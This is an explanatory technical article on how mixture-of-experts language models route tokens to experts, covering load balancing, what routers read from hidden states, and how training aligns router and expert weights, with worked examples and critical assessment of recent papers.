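# How trained neural networks organise their computation: expert routing and the reorganisation of representations during training

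## What it means to explain a network's organisation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, of which small language models have tens of millions and large ones hundreds of billions. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning which numbers multiply which, but a training procedure sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them in many small steps, each of which slightly improves the network's predictions on a batch of examples. Any division of labour in the finished network develops during training, and no design document describes it.

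Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover a description of how a network organises its computation from its weights and the numbers that pass through it as it runs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In language models, the work covers routing, since many current models contain a large number of small sub-networks and send each piece of text through only a few of them. It also covers how the model's internal representations form and change during training.

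### One token through a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which begin by looking up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a suite of open research models trained for studies of this kind. The vector has 512 numbers in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest.

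That vector starts the token's residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what the layer's attention step added and $f_\ell$ is what its feed-forward network added. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the input of each step. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues call it a communication channel, through which one layer writes information along some directions and a much later layer can read it, unless something in between has erased it.

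Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to $i$ and adds $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ to the stream at $i$. One set of learned parameters determines which positions the head reads from, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information it copies. For instance, at the end of "The keys to the cabinet", a head could copy the information that the subject is plural from "keys".

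The feed-forward network then treats each position separately, as $f = W_{out}\, g(W_{in} x)$, where $g$ is a simple non-linear function. Each row of $W_{in}$ acts as a pattern, and the output of $g$ for that row is the activation of one neuron. When the neuron is active, it adds the matching column of $W_{out}$ to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this layer as a memory with keys and values. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

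The final hidden state is a sum of the components' outputs, so a researcher can split each logit into direct contributions, one per component. The simplest contribution runs from the embedding straight to the unembedding and can only reflect which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A head may affect the logits mainly through later layers that use its output, and its direct contribution leaves out that effect.

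### The mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation because the model can hold many weights but use only a fraction of them at a time. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) built an open model with 64 experts per layer, 8 of them active for each token. The model uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion weights per token.

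Let $x$ be the hidden state that arrives at the layer. The router is a matrix $W$ with one row $w_i$ per expert, the router direction of that expert. The layer computes

$$z = Wx, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k(z)} p_i\, E_i(x)$$

and adds $y$ to the residual stream. Each score $z_i$ is the dot product of $w_i$ and $x$, so an expert scores high when the hidden state points along its router direction. Take four experts, $k = 2$, and a hidden state of only two numbers, $x = (2, 1)$:

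| Expert | Router direction | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.61 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | 0.03 |

The router picks experts 1 and 2, and the layer outputs $0.61\,E_1(x) + 0.22\,E_2(x)$. Experts 3 and 4 do not run. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another common version, in which the softmax comes after the selection, so the selected experts' weights sum to one. The same two experts would then get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

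### Why routing collapses, and two remedies

Early in training, expert 1 may happen to score slightly higher than the others on most tokens. Only the selected experts contribute to the prediction, so only they get a training signal. Expert 1 improves, the router learns to score it higher still, and it receives more tokens. The process never measures how well expert 3 would have handled those tokens. Pan and colleagues describe this tendency as self-reinforcing, and Muennighoff and colleagues observed it when they trained a model without any balancing. The first MoE layer initially sent all tokens to one expert and later sent some to a second, while the rest stayed nearly idle, as "dead weights". A run with balancing reached a lower loss than the unbalanced run after a few billion tokens. This collapse onto a few experts also wastes hardware, because large models spread their experts over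 many processors, and the other processors must wait for the busiest one.

The usual remedy is an auxiliary balancing loss, a penalty that training minimises along with the prediction error:

$$L_{bal} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

For a batch of tokens, $f_i$ is the share of routing choices that went to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gave it, and $N$ is the number of experts. If the router treated every token in the batch like the $x$ above, the shares would be ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the penalty would be about 1.7, compared with 1 for an even spread. The shares are computed from counts and have no useful gradient, so the penalty affects training through $P_i$, lowering the probabilities of whichever experts are getting the most tokens.

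Pan and colleagues' claim that the penalty reaches its minimum only at perfectly even load is too strong. If a router gave the four experts probabilities of 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24 on every token, the penalty would be 1.04, close to its value under even load, but experts 1 and 2 would still receive every token. The penalty's strength is also hard to set. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) multiplied the penalty by factors from 0 to 0.01 and found that low factors left the load poorly balanced and high ones made language modelling worse.

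Their own remedy drops the penalty and gives each expert a bias $b_i$ that acts only on selection. The router picks the $k$ experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$, where $s_i$ is the ordinary routing score after the softmax or a similar function, but it weights their outputs by $s_i$ alone. After each batch the bias moves by a fixed step, up if the expert got fewer tokens than average and down if it got more:

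$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

with $c_i$ the expert's token count, $\bar{c}$ the average count and $u = 0.001$ the step that worked best. In the four-expert example, a hundred batches in a row with too few tokens would give expert 3 a bias of 0.1. Leave the other biases at zero, and expert 3 now beats expert 2 by 0.24 to 0.22. The layer outputs $0.61\,E_1(x) + 0.14\,E_3(x)$: the bias got expert 3 into the selection and had no say in its weight.

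Wang and colleagues compared the auxiliary loss with the biases in models of 1 and 3 billion weights, using a sigmoid in place of the softmax. With the auxiliary loss, the busiest expert in a layer got on average 72 per cent more than its even share of tokens in the smaller model and 52 per cent more in the larger. With the biases, it got 4 per cent more in both. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was also slightly lower with the biases, at 9.50 rather than 9.56 in the smaller model and 7.92 rather than 7.97 in the larger. The biases add no gradient, but they affect which tokens each expert trains on, so they too can shape the router.

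### Features and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the hidden state $h$. If $v$ is the direction for "this text is French", the dot product $v \cdot h$ is large on French tokens and small elsewhere.

Networks appear to need more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that, halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of them have to write into it. A network can store the extra features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, a hidden state of two numbers can hold three features with directions 120 degrees apart: French at (1, 0), LaTeX code at (−0.5, 0.87) and dates at (−0.5, −0.87). When only French is present, the hidden state's dot products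 with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and neurons that set negative values to zero recover the right answer exactly. When French and LaTeX occur together, both readings drop to 0.5, so the scheme relies on features seldom occurring together.

A single neuron is hard to interpret when it responds to unrelated things. For example, if the first number in a hidden state is −0.5 for both LaTeX and dates, a neuron that fires on negative values there will respond to both. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic.

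Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo the overlap. An SAE is a second network that takes a hidden state $h$, computes a long list of activations $a_j$, almost all zero, and rebuilds $h$ as a weighted sum $\sum_j a_j d_j$ of learned directions $d_j$. Its training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total activation. On the two-number states above, an SAE with three units could recover the French, LaTeX and date directions. On a real model, nobody has the true list of directions to check against, and the result varies with the number of units and the strength of the activation penalty.

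A probe starts from a property the researcher has already chosen. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used 58 such properties, including parts of speech and kinds of code. For each property, they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the property and half without, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart using the activations of a few neurons, sometimes just one. They count success with a single neuron as a sign that the neuron is monosemantic. This evidence is not conclusive, because the neuron might also fire on something absent from the collected tokens.

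A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The attention head that fetches "plural" from "keys" and the later neurons that use this to favour "are" over "is" would form a small circuit. An intervention is a deliberate change to the network's internals, made to see what the output depends on. A researcher could force the router in the example to use expert 3 instead of expert 1 and compare the next-token probabilities. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training, such as Biderman and colleagues' copy of each Pythia model after 1,000 steps.

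### What a component reads, what it changes, what produced it

Explaining a component such as a router can mean answering at least three questions: what information it reads, how its choice changes the output, and what in training produced it. An experiment designed to answer one of these questions seldom answers another, and they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a probe on the hidden states that enter an MoE layer detects French text with 99 per cent accuracy. The router may still not sort tokens by language, because the hidden state affects routing only through the router's scores. With 64 experts and a hidden state of 2,048 dimensions, the state can change along at least 1,984 independent directions without changing any score. If the French direction is one of them, language does not affect the routing, even though the probe can detect it.

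Even if the router does respond to French and sends those tokens to expert 1 rather than expert 3, the choice might not affect the output. The two experts could compute nearly the same thing or, as Herbst and colleagues note, the selected expert's output may still be close to zero. We would have to intervene on the network to find out. The probe also can't show how the routing arose, because it came from one finished set of weights. It would give the same result whether French was separable from the first training steps, because French words have their own embeddings, or the balancing rule drove French tokens towards an idle expert.

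An SAE is more useful than a single probe because it provides a list of candidate features, and interventions along their directions can show which ones affect routing and which affect the output. But even a perfect list wouldn't show how the features arose. One training run could form its French feature in the first thousand steps and another only near the end, from different documents, and both could finish with the same feature in the same place.

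### Open checkpoints

For a long time, researchers could not answer that question for language models because developers published little besides the final weights. Biderman and colleagues surveyed the model suites available in 2023 and counted two checkpoints for OPT, eight for BLOOM and thirty for GPT-Neo. Pythia has 154 for each of its 16 models. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Each size has one version trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and one trained on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, and researchers can reconstruct the exact contents of every batch.

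This allows an experiment on training. Biderman and colleagues took four of the models back to a checkpoint 7 per cent before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and reran the training from there. At every size, the retrained model showed less gender stereotyping on a test that links pronouns to occupations, and the 6.9-billion-weight model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Since the rest of the text and its order stayed the same, the pronoun change is the natural explanation. The result shows that pronoun frequencies late in training can change the bias, but it does not establish whether the original frequencies created it. The experiment also measured the models' answers without examining the circuits behind them.

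Studying checkpoints without retraining gives weaker evidence, but it can still refute a hypothesis. Several of Pythia's developers had expected a model to memorise text from late in training more readily, but found that memorised passages occurred at an even rate throughout. Other findings show only when a change happened, not why. For example, from about step 65,000, some 45 per cent of the way through training, models with 2.8 billion or more weights began to do better on questions whose terms were frequent in the training data.

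Later releases extended the method to newer models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every intermediate checkpoint and the training data for models of 7 and 32 billion weights, including those from the later training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The main resource for MoE models is OLMoE, which comes with its data, code and a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) follows the same texts through 43 OLMoE checkpoints, 34 of them from pretraining. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses Pythia, two generations of OLMo, and LLM360 to test whether skills emerge in a similar order in models trained on different data.

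The checkpoint suites have gaps. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out Pythia's 2.8-billion-weight model because its checkpoints may not match the published data order. Rerunning a large model from the start is seldom practical. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors for the base training of their 32-billion-weight model. Early routing is also hard to study with these suites. Pythia's models, which have checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, contain no experts. OLMoE does have experts, but its checkpoints are some 20 billion tokens apart. Muennighoff and colleagues found that its routing settles early in pretraining, so much of that settling may well happen before the first checkpoint.

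## What the router reads when it chooses an expert

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for router scores in MoE models with published weights as $z = Wx + b$, where $b$ contains a fixed bias for each expert. The bias is the same for every token, so any difference between the routing of two tokens must come from $Wx$. We can therefore work out from the weights alone which information the router can read.

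### Splitting the hidden state

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split the hidden state that arrives at an MoE layer into two perpendicular parts:

$$x = x_{vis} + x_{blind}$$

The visible part lies in the span of the router directions. The blind part is perpendicular to every router direction, so it adds zero to every score.

To find the split, they take the singular value decomposition of the router matrix, $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit directions, and $\Sigma$ contains the factor by which $W$ stretches each one. The directions with non-zero factors span the same space as the router directions. Projecting $x$ onto them gives $x_{vis} = VV^\top x$, where $V$ keeps only those columns, and the blind part is the rest of $x$. The method has no parameters to train or tune.

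Suppose a hidden state has three numbers and there are two experts, with router directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For $x = (3, 1, 2)$ the scores are 4 and 2. The router reads the sum of the first two numbers but not their difference, so the visible part of $x$ is (2, 2, 2) and the blind part is (1, −1, 0). Multiplying the blind part by ten changes $x$ to (12, −8, 2), but the scores are still 4 and 2.

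The guarantee applies to the vector that enters the router, after layer normalisation. Enlarging the blind part of the raw residual stream lengthens the whole vector, so normalisation shrinks the visible part. All the products $w_i \cdot x$ shrink by the same factor, which preserves their order but can change the experts' weights. If the router then adds a bias to these products, the selection can change too. The blind part also affects the output, because the selected experts process all of $x$.

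Some of the visible part doesn't affect the choice either. Adding (0.5, 0.5, 1) to the hidden state in the example raises both scores by 1, which changes neither their order nor the softmax probabilities. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, remove such common shifts by subtracting the average router direction from each row of $W$. With $N$ experts, at most $N-1$ directions then remain. In the four models they examined, these directions were enough to reproduce the choice of experts exactly.

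### What each part predicts

Ye and colleagues applied their split to six models with 7 to 106 billion weights and 32 to 128 experts per layer. The visible part takes up at most 1 to 6 per cent of the dimensions, depending on the model. They trained probes on about 2 million tokens of web text to predict a token's top-scoring expert at the current layer and at the next one, using one part alone.

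| Probe input | Expert at the current layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind part | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99 per cent is a check on the method rather than a discovery, since the visible part fixes the scores by construction.

The 67 per cent is harder to understand, because the blind part can't affect the current choice. The two parts are perpendicular for each token, but they can still vary together across tokens. Suppose that tokens in computer code have the hidden state (3, 1, 2) from the example and go to expert 1. Tokens in prose have the hidden state (−0.5, 1.5, 3), which gives scores of 1 and 3, so they go to expert 2. The blind parts are (1, −1, 0) for code and (−1, 1, 0) for prose. A probe could predict the expert perfectly from the blind parts, but swapping them would not change either choice. In a real model,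 an earlier layer that detects code will probably write along a direction with both visible and blind components. Ye and colleagues call the link between the blind part and the current choice purely correlative.

They interpret the figures for the next layer as evidence that experts turn content in the current router's blind part into a signal the next router can use, but the figures don't establish this. The next router has its own directions, and if these are unrelated to the current router's, nearly all of what it reads will come from the current blind part, even if the experts do nothing. They report no comparison with a random set of directions of the same size, which would help to separate the two explanations. Their statement that the visible part contains "almost no information" about the next choice is also too strong. A guess among 32 to 128 equally used experts would be right 1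 to 3 per cent of the time, far below the 35 per cent achieved from the visible part.

Their claim that the routing signal "rotates" from layer to layer while the content accumulates has a similar problem. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between adjacent layers, the blind parts had a similarity of 0.75 to 0.90 through most of the network, and the visible parts were much less alike. But suppose the hidden state in OLMoE did not change between two layers, and the two layers' routers read unrelated sets of 64 directions out of 2,048. The similarity would average about 0.03 for the visible parts and 0.97 for the blind parts. Much of the apparent rotation may therefore come from the routers reading different directions, which would also happen with random initial weights.

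Labzin and colleagues found more continuity between layers in what routers read once they allowed for these differences in coordinates. They rotated each layer's visible states so that the same tokens lined up as closely as possible, then fitted a single linear rule to predict each layer's visible state from the previous layer's. The rule explained 39 to 71 per cent of the variance, compared with 3 to 22 per cent without the alignment. Fitting a separate rule for each layer raised this only to 49 to 79 per cent. When they replaced the real routing states in layers 9 to 13 of a Granite model with the rule's predictions, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.007, compared with 0.15 when they applied the same procedure to random directions.

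A control experiment in OLMoE compared the 63 directions visible to the router with the 63 along which the hidden state varies most. The high-variance directions were easier to predict from layer to layer, with 79 per cent of the variance explained, compared with 50 per cent for the visible directions. But the high-variance directions recovered only 67 per cent of the selected experts, while the visible directions recovered nearly all of them. Predictability across layers therefore seems to be a general property of the residual stream rather than specific to routing.

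Within the visible part, some coordinates matter much more than others. Ye and colleagues found that router weights tend to be largest where the hidden state already has its largest values, with an average correlation of about 0.6. A probe on the largest 2 per cent of coordinates, about 40 numbers in OLMoE, predicted the top expert 31 to 78 per cent of the time in the layers they list. A probe on random sets of the same size did so 1 to 6 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues call the large coordinates "causally sufficient" for routing, but testing that would require removing the other coordinates and running the router itself.

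### Language, token identity and position

Ye and colleagues next measured how much information each part carries about three surface properties: the language of the text, the token's identity, and its position in the sequence. In all six models, the blind part carried more information about all three. The gap was widest in the middle layers and narrowed towards the first and last. They concluded that these properties "do not drive expert selection through the core of the network".

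The comparison is uneven because the blind part has at least 15 times as many dimensions as the visible part, so it would probably yield more information under almost any split. The low level of surface information in the visible part of the middle layers is better evidence.

Taken together, the expert selections across a model's layers nevertheless reveal a lot about the token. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained networks to reconstruct text using only the expert selections of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Given one token's selections across all 24 layers, the networks identified the token from a vocabulary of 201,088 with 63.1 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 91.2 per cent when they were given the selections for a sequence of 32 tokens.

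These results are compatible with a weak signal at each layer. The model picks 4 of 32 experts per layer, which allows 35,960 combinations, or about 15 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the layers' selections add up to at most 206 bits, but specifying a token takes fewer than 18, so each layer needs to reveal only a little about the token. Their decoder also received the selections from the earliest layers, where Ye and colleagues did find surface information in the visible part. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test the middle layers separately.

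### Expert paths

A sequence of routing choices can be precise even if each choice is coarse. Ye and colleagues define a token's expert path as the list of top-scoring experts, one from each layer in a run of layers, ignoring the other experts that also process the token. They plotted 500 paths for the colon through the 48 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paths formed distinct bundles depending on whether the colon marked a type in Python code, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes.

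They then recorded the paths that about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens took through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. "Overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning followed one path, and "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat followed another. They describe these groups as representative of thousands of others.

For a quantitative test, they used only the visible part to sort tokens into 32 clusters at each of the nine layers, then grouped tokens that shared a cluster at every layer. They did the same with the blind part and with the full hidden state. They sampled 100 groups of each kind, discarded about 5 per cent, which an automated rater found uninterpretable, and counted the distinct tokens among ten examples from each remaining group. Groups averaged 4.3 distinct tokens for the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the full state.

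Groups based on the blind part were just as interpretable, but mostly because they repeated the same token. Groups based on the visible part contained different tokens with similar functions. This supports the idea that routing in these layers follows function more than spelling, although the test used clusters of hidden states instead of the actual paths. The test also didn't compare the visible part with 32 random directions. Keeping only those directions would also lose detail, and might group different tokens too.

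The paths are precise partly because there are so many of them. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, so two tokens that match at all nine layers have passed a strict test of similarity. Almost any series of coarse, content-based sortings would produce narrow groups. A shared path also doesn't show that the tokens need those particular experts. Showing that would take experiments that force tokens onto other paths.

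### Do similar hidden states get the same experts?

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the same linear formula and ask when two tokens will receive similar scores. Their Proposition 1 says that for any two hidden states $x_i$ and $x_j$,

$$\|Wx_i - Wx_j\| \;\le\; \|W\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(x_i - x_j)\| \;+\; \|W(I-\Pi)(x_i - x_j)\|$$

The double bars mean the length of a vector or, for a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The projection $\Pi$ keeps only the main directions of the data, which Wang and colleagues find by applying a singular value decomposition to a large table of hidden states. The proposition limits how far apart two tokens' scores can be. The first term is the distance between their hidden states along the main directions, multiplied by the largest factor by which the router can stretch it. The second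 is the contribution of all the other directions, which Wang and colleagues expect to be small.

The proof splits the difference $x_i - x_j$ into its component along the main directions and the remainder, and applies $W$ to each. The distance between the two scores is at most the sum of the resulting lengths, and the stretch factor limits the first length. For the two-expert router above, the largest stretch is $\sqrt{2}$. If we keep all the directions, there is no remainder, so two hidden states that are 0.1 apart have scores at most about 0.14 apart.

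This is true of any matrix, including an untrained router with random weights. To examine trained models, Wang and colleagues compared every pair of tokens in 16 passages of web text at the middle layer of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, but the scores of pairs with very different hidden states ranged from nearly identical to far apart, so the plot is triangular. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the score differences were far below the limit, so the proposition is a poor guide to how much a given pair's scores will differ.

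The pattern was similar for whole passages. Among 100 passages of web text and 100 of mathematics, those with more similar average hidden states also used more similar experts. A web passage and a mathematics passage tended to have less similar hidden states than two passages from the same collection, which may be a simple reason why models often use different experts for different subjects.

Two tokens can use similar experts without having similar hidden states, although Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that hidden-state similarity is "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity in expert use. The triangle plot contains many pairs with different hidden states and similar scores, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that such tokens can activate similar experts. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (12, −8, 2) are almost 13 apart but have exactly the same scores because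 their visible parts are identical. Two tokens get identical scores if and only if their visible parts are identical, but they can share experts without identical scores, because many different sets of scores produce the same top $k$.

Similar states can also go to different experts, because the router turns continuous scores into an all-or-nothing selection. Suppose the two-expert router selects only one expert. The state (1, 1, 1.99) gets scores of 2 and 1.99 and goes to expert 1, while (1, 1, 2.01) gets 2 and 2.01 and goes to expert 2. According to Labzin and colleagues, the selection stays the same if every score changes by less than $\gamma/2$, where $\gamma$ is the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected one. A change that doesn't affect the selection for one token can therefore change it for another whose scores are nearly tied. Nuriyev and Kulp note that rounding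 errors alone can occasionally change the selection between two runs of the same text.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that near-ties are common among the lower-ranked experts. They removed the minor directions from hidden states at the tenth layer, keeping 1,200 of 2,048, and compared the routing of 50,000 tokens before and after. The top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40 per cent of tokens. Some of these experts may only have swapped ranks within the selection, but the result still counts against the proposition, which treats such minor directions as negligible. Similar hidden states do tend to share experts, especially the top-ranked one.

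### The same token in different contexts

In an early study, *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 32 experts per MoE layer and found that individual tokens went overwhelmingly to a few fixed experts. This was true even of "ed", which ends many different words, and "an", which can be a word or part of one. They concluded that the model "simply routes based on the Token ID", and called this context-independent specialisation. The result is surprising because attention adds information about the surrounding text to a token's hidden state, which we would expect to make routing depend on context, particularly in later layers. They saw the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral, whose experts they suspected had started as copies of an existing network without experts.

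Wang and colleagues tested the token "apple" in gpt-oss-20b, once in an everyday context and once in a coding context. The two uses shared most of their experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. These are only two examples, but a broader test also suggests that context affects routing. When the researchers shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 passages, the routers' top probabilities fell. The tokens were the same, so their order must have affected the scores.

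Wang and colleagues attribute Xue and colleagues' contrary finding to insufficient training, but more training of the same kind might not have changed it. When Xue and colleagues compared checkpoints, they found that the experts chosen for the tokens "ed" and "an" settled very early and then hardly changed, even when the training data and objective did. Differences in measurement may explain more of the disagreement. Xue and colleagues pooled all occurrences of a token, which shows the experts it is usually routed to but can hide systematic differences between contexts. They also plotted only the third MoE layer, although they report seeing no significant differences across layers.

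Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, compared individual occurrences layer by layer. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts per layer, write 851 complete C programs from one prompt. They then lined up the programs and measured the overlap between the experts selected at matching positions, dividing the number of shared experts by the number of distinct experts in the two selections. The table gives the results for programs that differed in substance, judged by whether they compiled to different instructions.

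| Layer | Overlap, same token | Overlap, different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 38 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.71 means that two occurrences of the same token share between six and seven of their eight experts, and 0.49 means they share about five. They share fewer experts after the first layer, as one would expect if context matters more there.

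At layer 14, the expert overlap for the same token is still more than twice that for different tokens, which doesn't support Hayashi and colleagues' claim that context "dominates" in the middle layers. The overlap for different tokens is well above their chance level of 0.016, but that baseline assumes that the model uses all experts equally. One expert was selected at 67 per cent of positions in layer 14, and experts selected this often raise the overlap between any two tokens. The experiment also used only programs for a single sorting task, in which two occurrences of a token often have the same function, so it can't show whether the remaining similarity comes from the token itself or from its function.

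### What forms the hidden state

Before the router scores "apple" in a coding context, earlier layers have added whatever information distinguishes this use from the fruit. The formula $Wx + b$ shows how that information affects the choice, but not how it got into $x$. To explain the routing, we therefore have to look at the earlier attention heads and feed-forward networks that wrote to the residual stream. In an MoE model, these include the experts that earlier routers selected, so a routing choice at one layer can affect routing in later layers.

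In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used features from sparse autoencoders to predict which experts gpt-oss-20b would select. Their predictions reached an average F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would mean no missed selections and no false alarms. These features describe the hidden state in terms people can understand, but they don't show which earlier components produced them.

The hidden state may also have little to do with the subject of the text. Wang and colleagues found that in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts while the model was reading them. The experts diverged once the model began to answer the question. The researchers suspect that the hidden states in these layers already reflect the model's upcoming output, which opens with the same fixed formula whatever the prompt.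 Consistent with this, removing the special formatting that marks the text as a chat made the activated experts less similar.

The same experiment shows how easily one could mistake little-used experts for useless ones. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in the last two layers, the prediction loss rose by less than 10 per cent on prompts but substantially on text that included the model's answers.

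## How training gives the router its directions

A router direction and the weights of its expert both start as random numbers. For routing to work well, training must bring the two into some correspondence, so that each expert receives tokens it can use. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) argue in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that this correspondence follows from how gradients pass through an MoE layer.

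### Two gradients along the same hidden state

The gradient of a weight measures how the prediction loss $L$ would respond to a small change in that weight. Gradient descent then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Experts in current models have two input matrices, called gate and up, whose results they multiply neuron by neuron. Let $u_k$ be one row of either matrix in a selected expert $i$. The row acts on the hidden state through the dot product $u_k \cdot x$, just as the router does through $w_i \cdot x$. The chain rule therefore gives

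$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \gamma_i\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k} = \delta_k\, x$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_k$ are single numbers that differ from token to token. Each token moves both vectors along its own hidden state, by different amounts. Over many tokens, the router direction and the expert's input rows both become weighted sums of the hidden states that the router sent to that expert. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

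We can work out $\gamma_i$ for a layer that applies the softmax after selection. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $y$, then

$$\gamma_i = p_i\,\big(g \cdot E_i(x) - g \cdot y\big)$$

When expert $i$'s output would lower the loss more than the mixture does, $\gamma_i$ is negative and gradient descent moves $w_i$ towards $x$. Ahrac and colleagues leave the second term out of their formula. This omission changes the size of the step and can change its sign, but the step still lies along $x$.

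Take a router direction $w = (0.5, 0)$, one input row $u = (0, 0.5)$ and a learning rate of 0.1. Two tokens arrive in turn, with made-up coefficients:

| Step | $x$ | $\gamma$ | $\delta$ | $w$ afterwards | $u$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | −0.5 | −1 | (0.6, 0.05) | (0.2, 0.6) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | −1 | −0.5 | (0.7, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.7) |

The two vectors started out perpendicular, and after two steps their cosine similarity is 0.63. This result depends on the signs of $\delta$. With $\delta$ at +1 and +0.5, the same two tokens would have taken $u$ to (−0.25, 0.3), for a similarity of −0.34. Training on the same tokens therefore doesn't guarantee that the weights align. Ahrac and colleagues acknowledge a further reason in an appendix. Most language models train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so the step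 no longer points exactly along $x$.

Their claim that unselected experts' router directions get no gradient from the prediction loss also needs a condition, which is that the softmax comes after selection. If the softmax runs over all the experts first, raising an unselected expert's score lowers the selected experts' weights, so the unselected expert's router direction gets a gradient of $-p_j (g \cdot y)\,x$. In the four-expert example at the start, expert 3 had a probability of 0.14, so its router direction would move even though it never processed the token.

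### Do experts respond more strongly to tokens the router prefers?

If the router's and expert's weights reflect the same training history, a token with a high router score should also produce large values inside the expert. Ahrac and colleagues tested this in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. For each selected expert, they compared the router score with the length of the vector that the gate or up matrix produced. Higher scores were associated with longer vectors in all three models. Using length avoids the sign problem because a row that points along $-x$ gives a large negative response to $x$, which increases the length as much as a positive response of the same size.

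A long hidden state could raise both quantities even if they weren't coupled. Comparing selected and unselected experts on the same token removes this problem, but the results were mixed. In OLMoE, selected experts responded more strongly in all 16 layers with both matrices. In Qwen, they did so in all 48 layers with the gate matrix but in only 13 with the up matrix. In DeepSeek, they did so in 39 of 40 layers with the up matrix but in only 22 with the gate matrix, for which the average difference was close to zero. The derivation applies equally to both matrices, so it can't explain these differences between the models.

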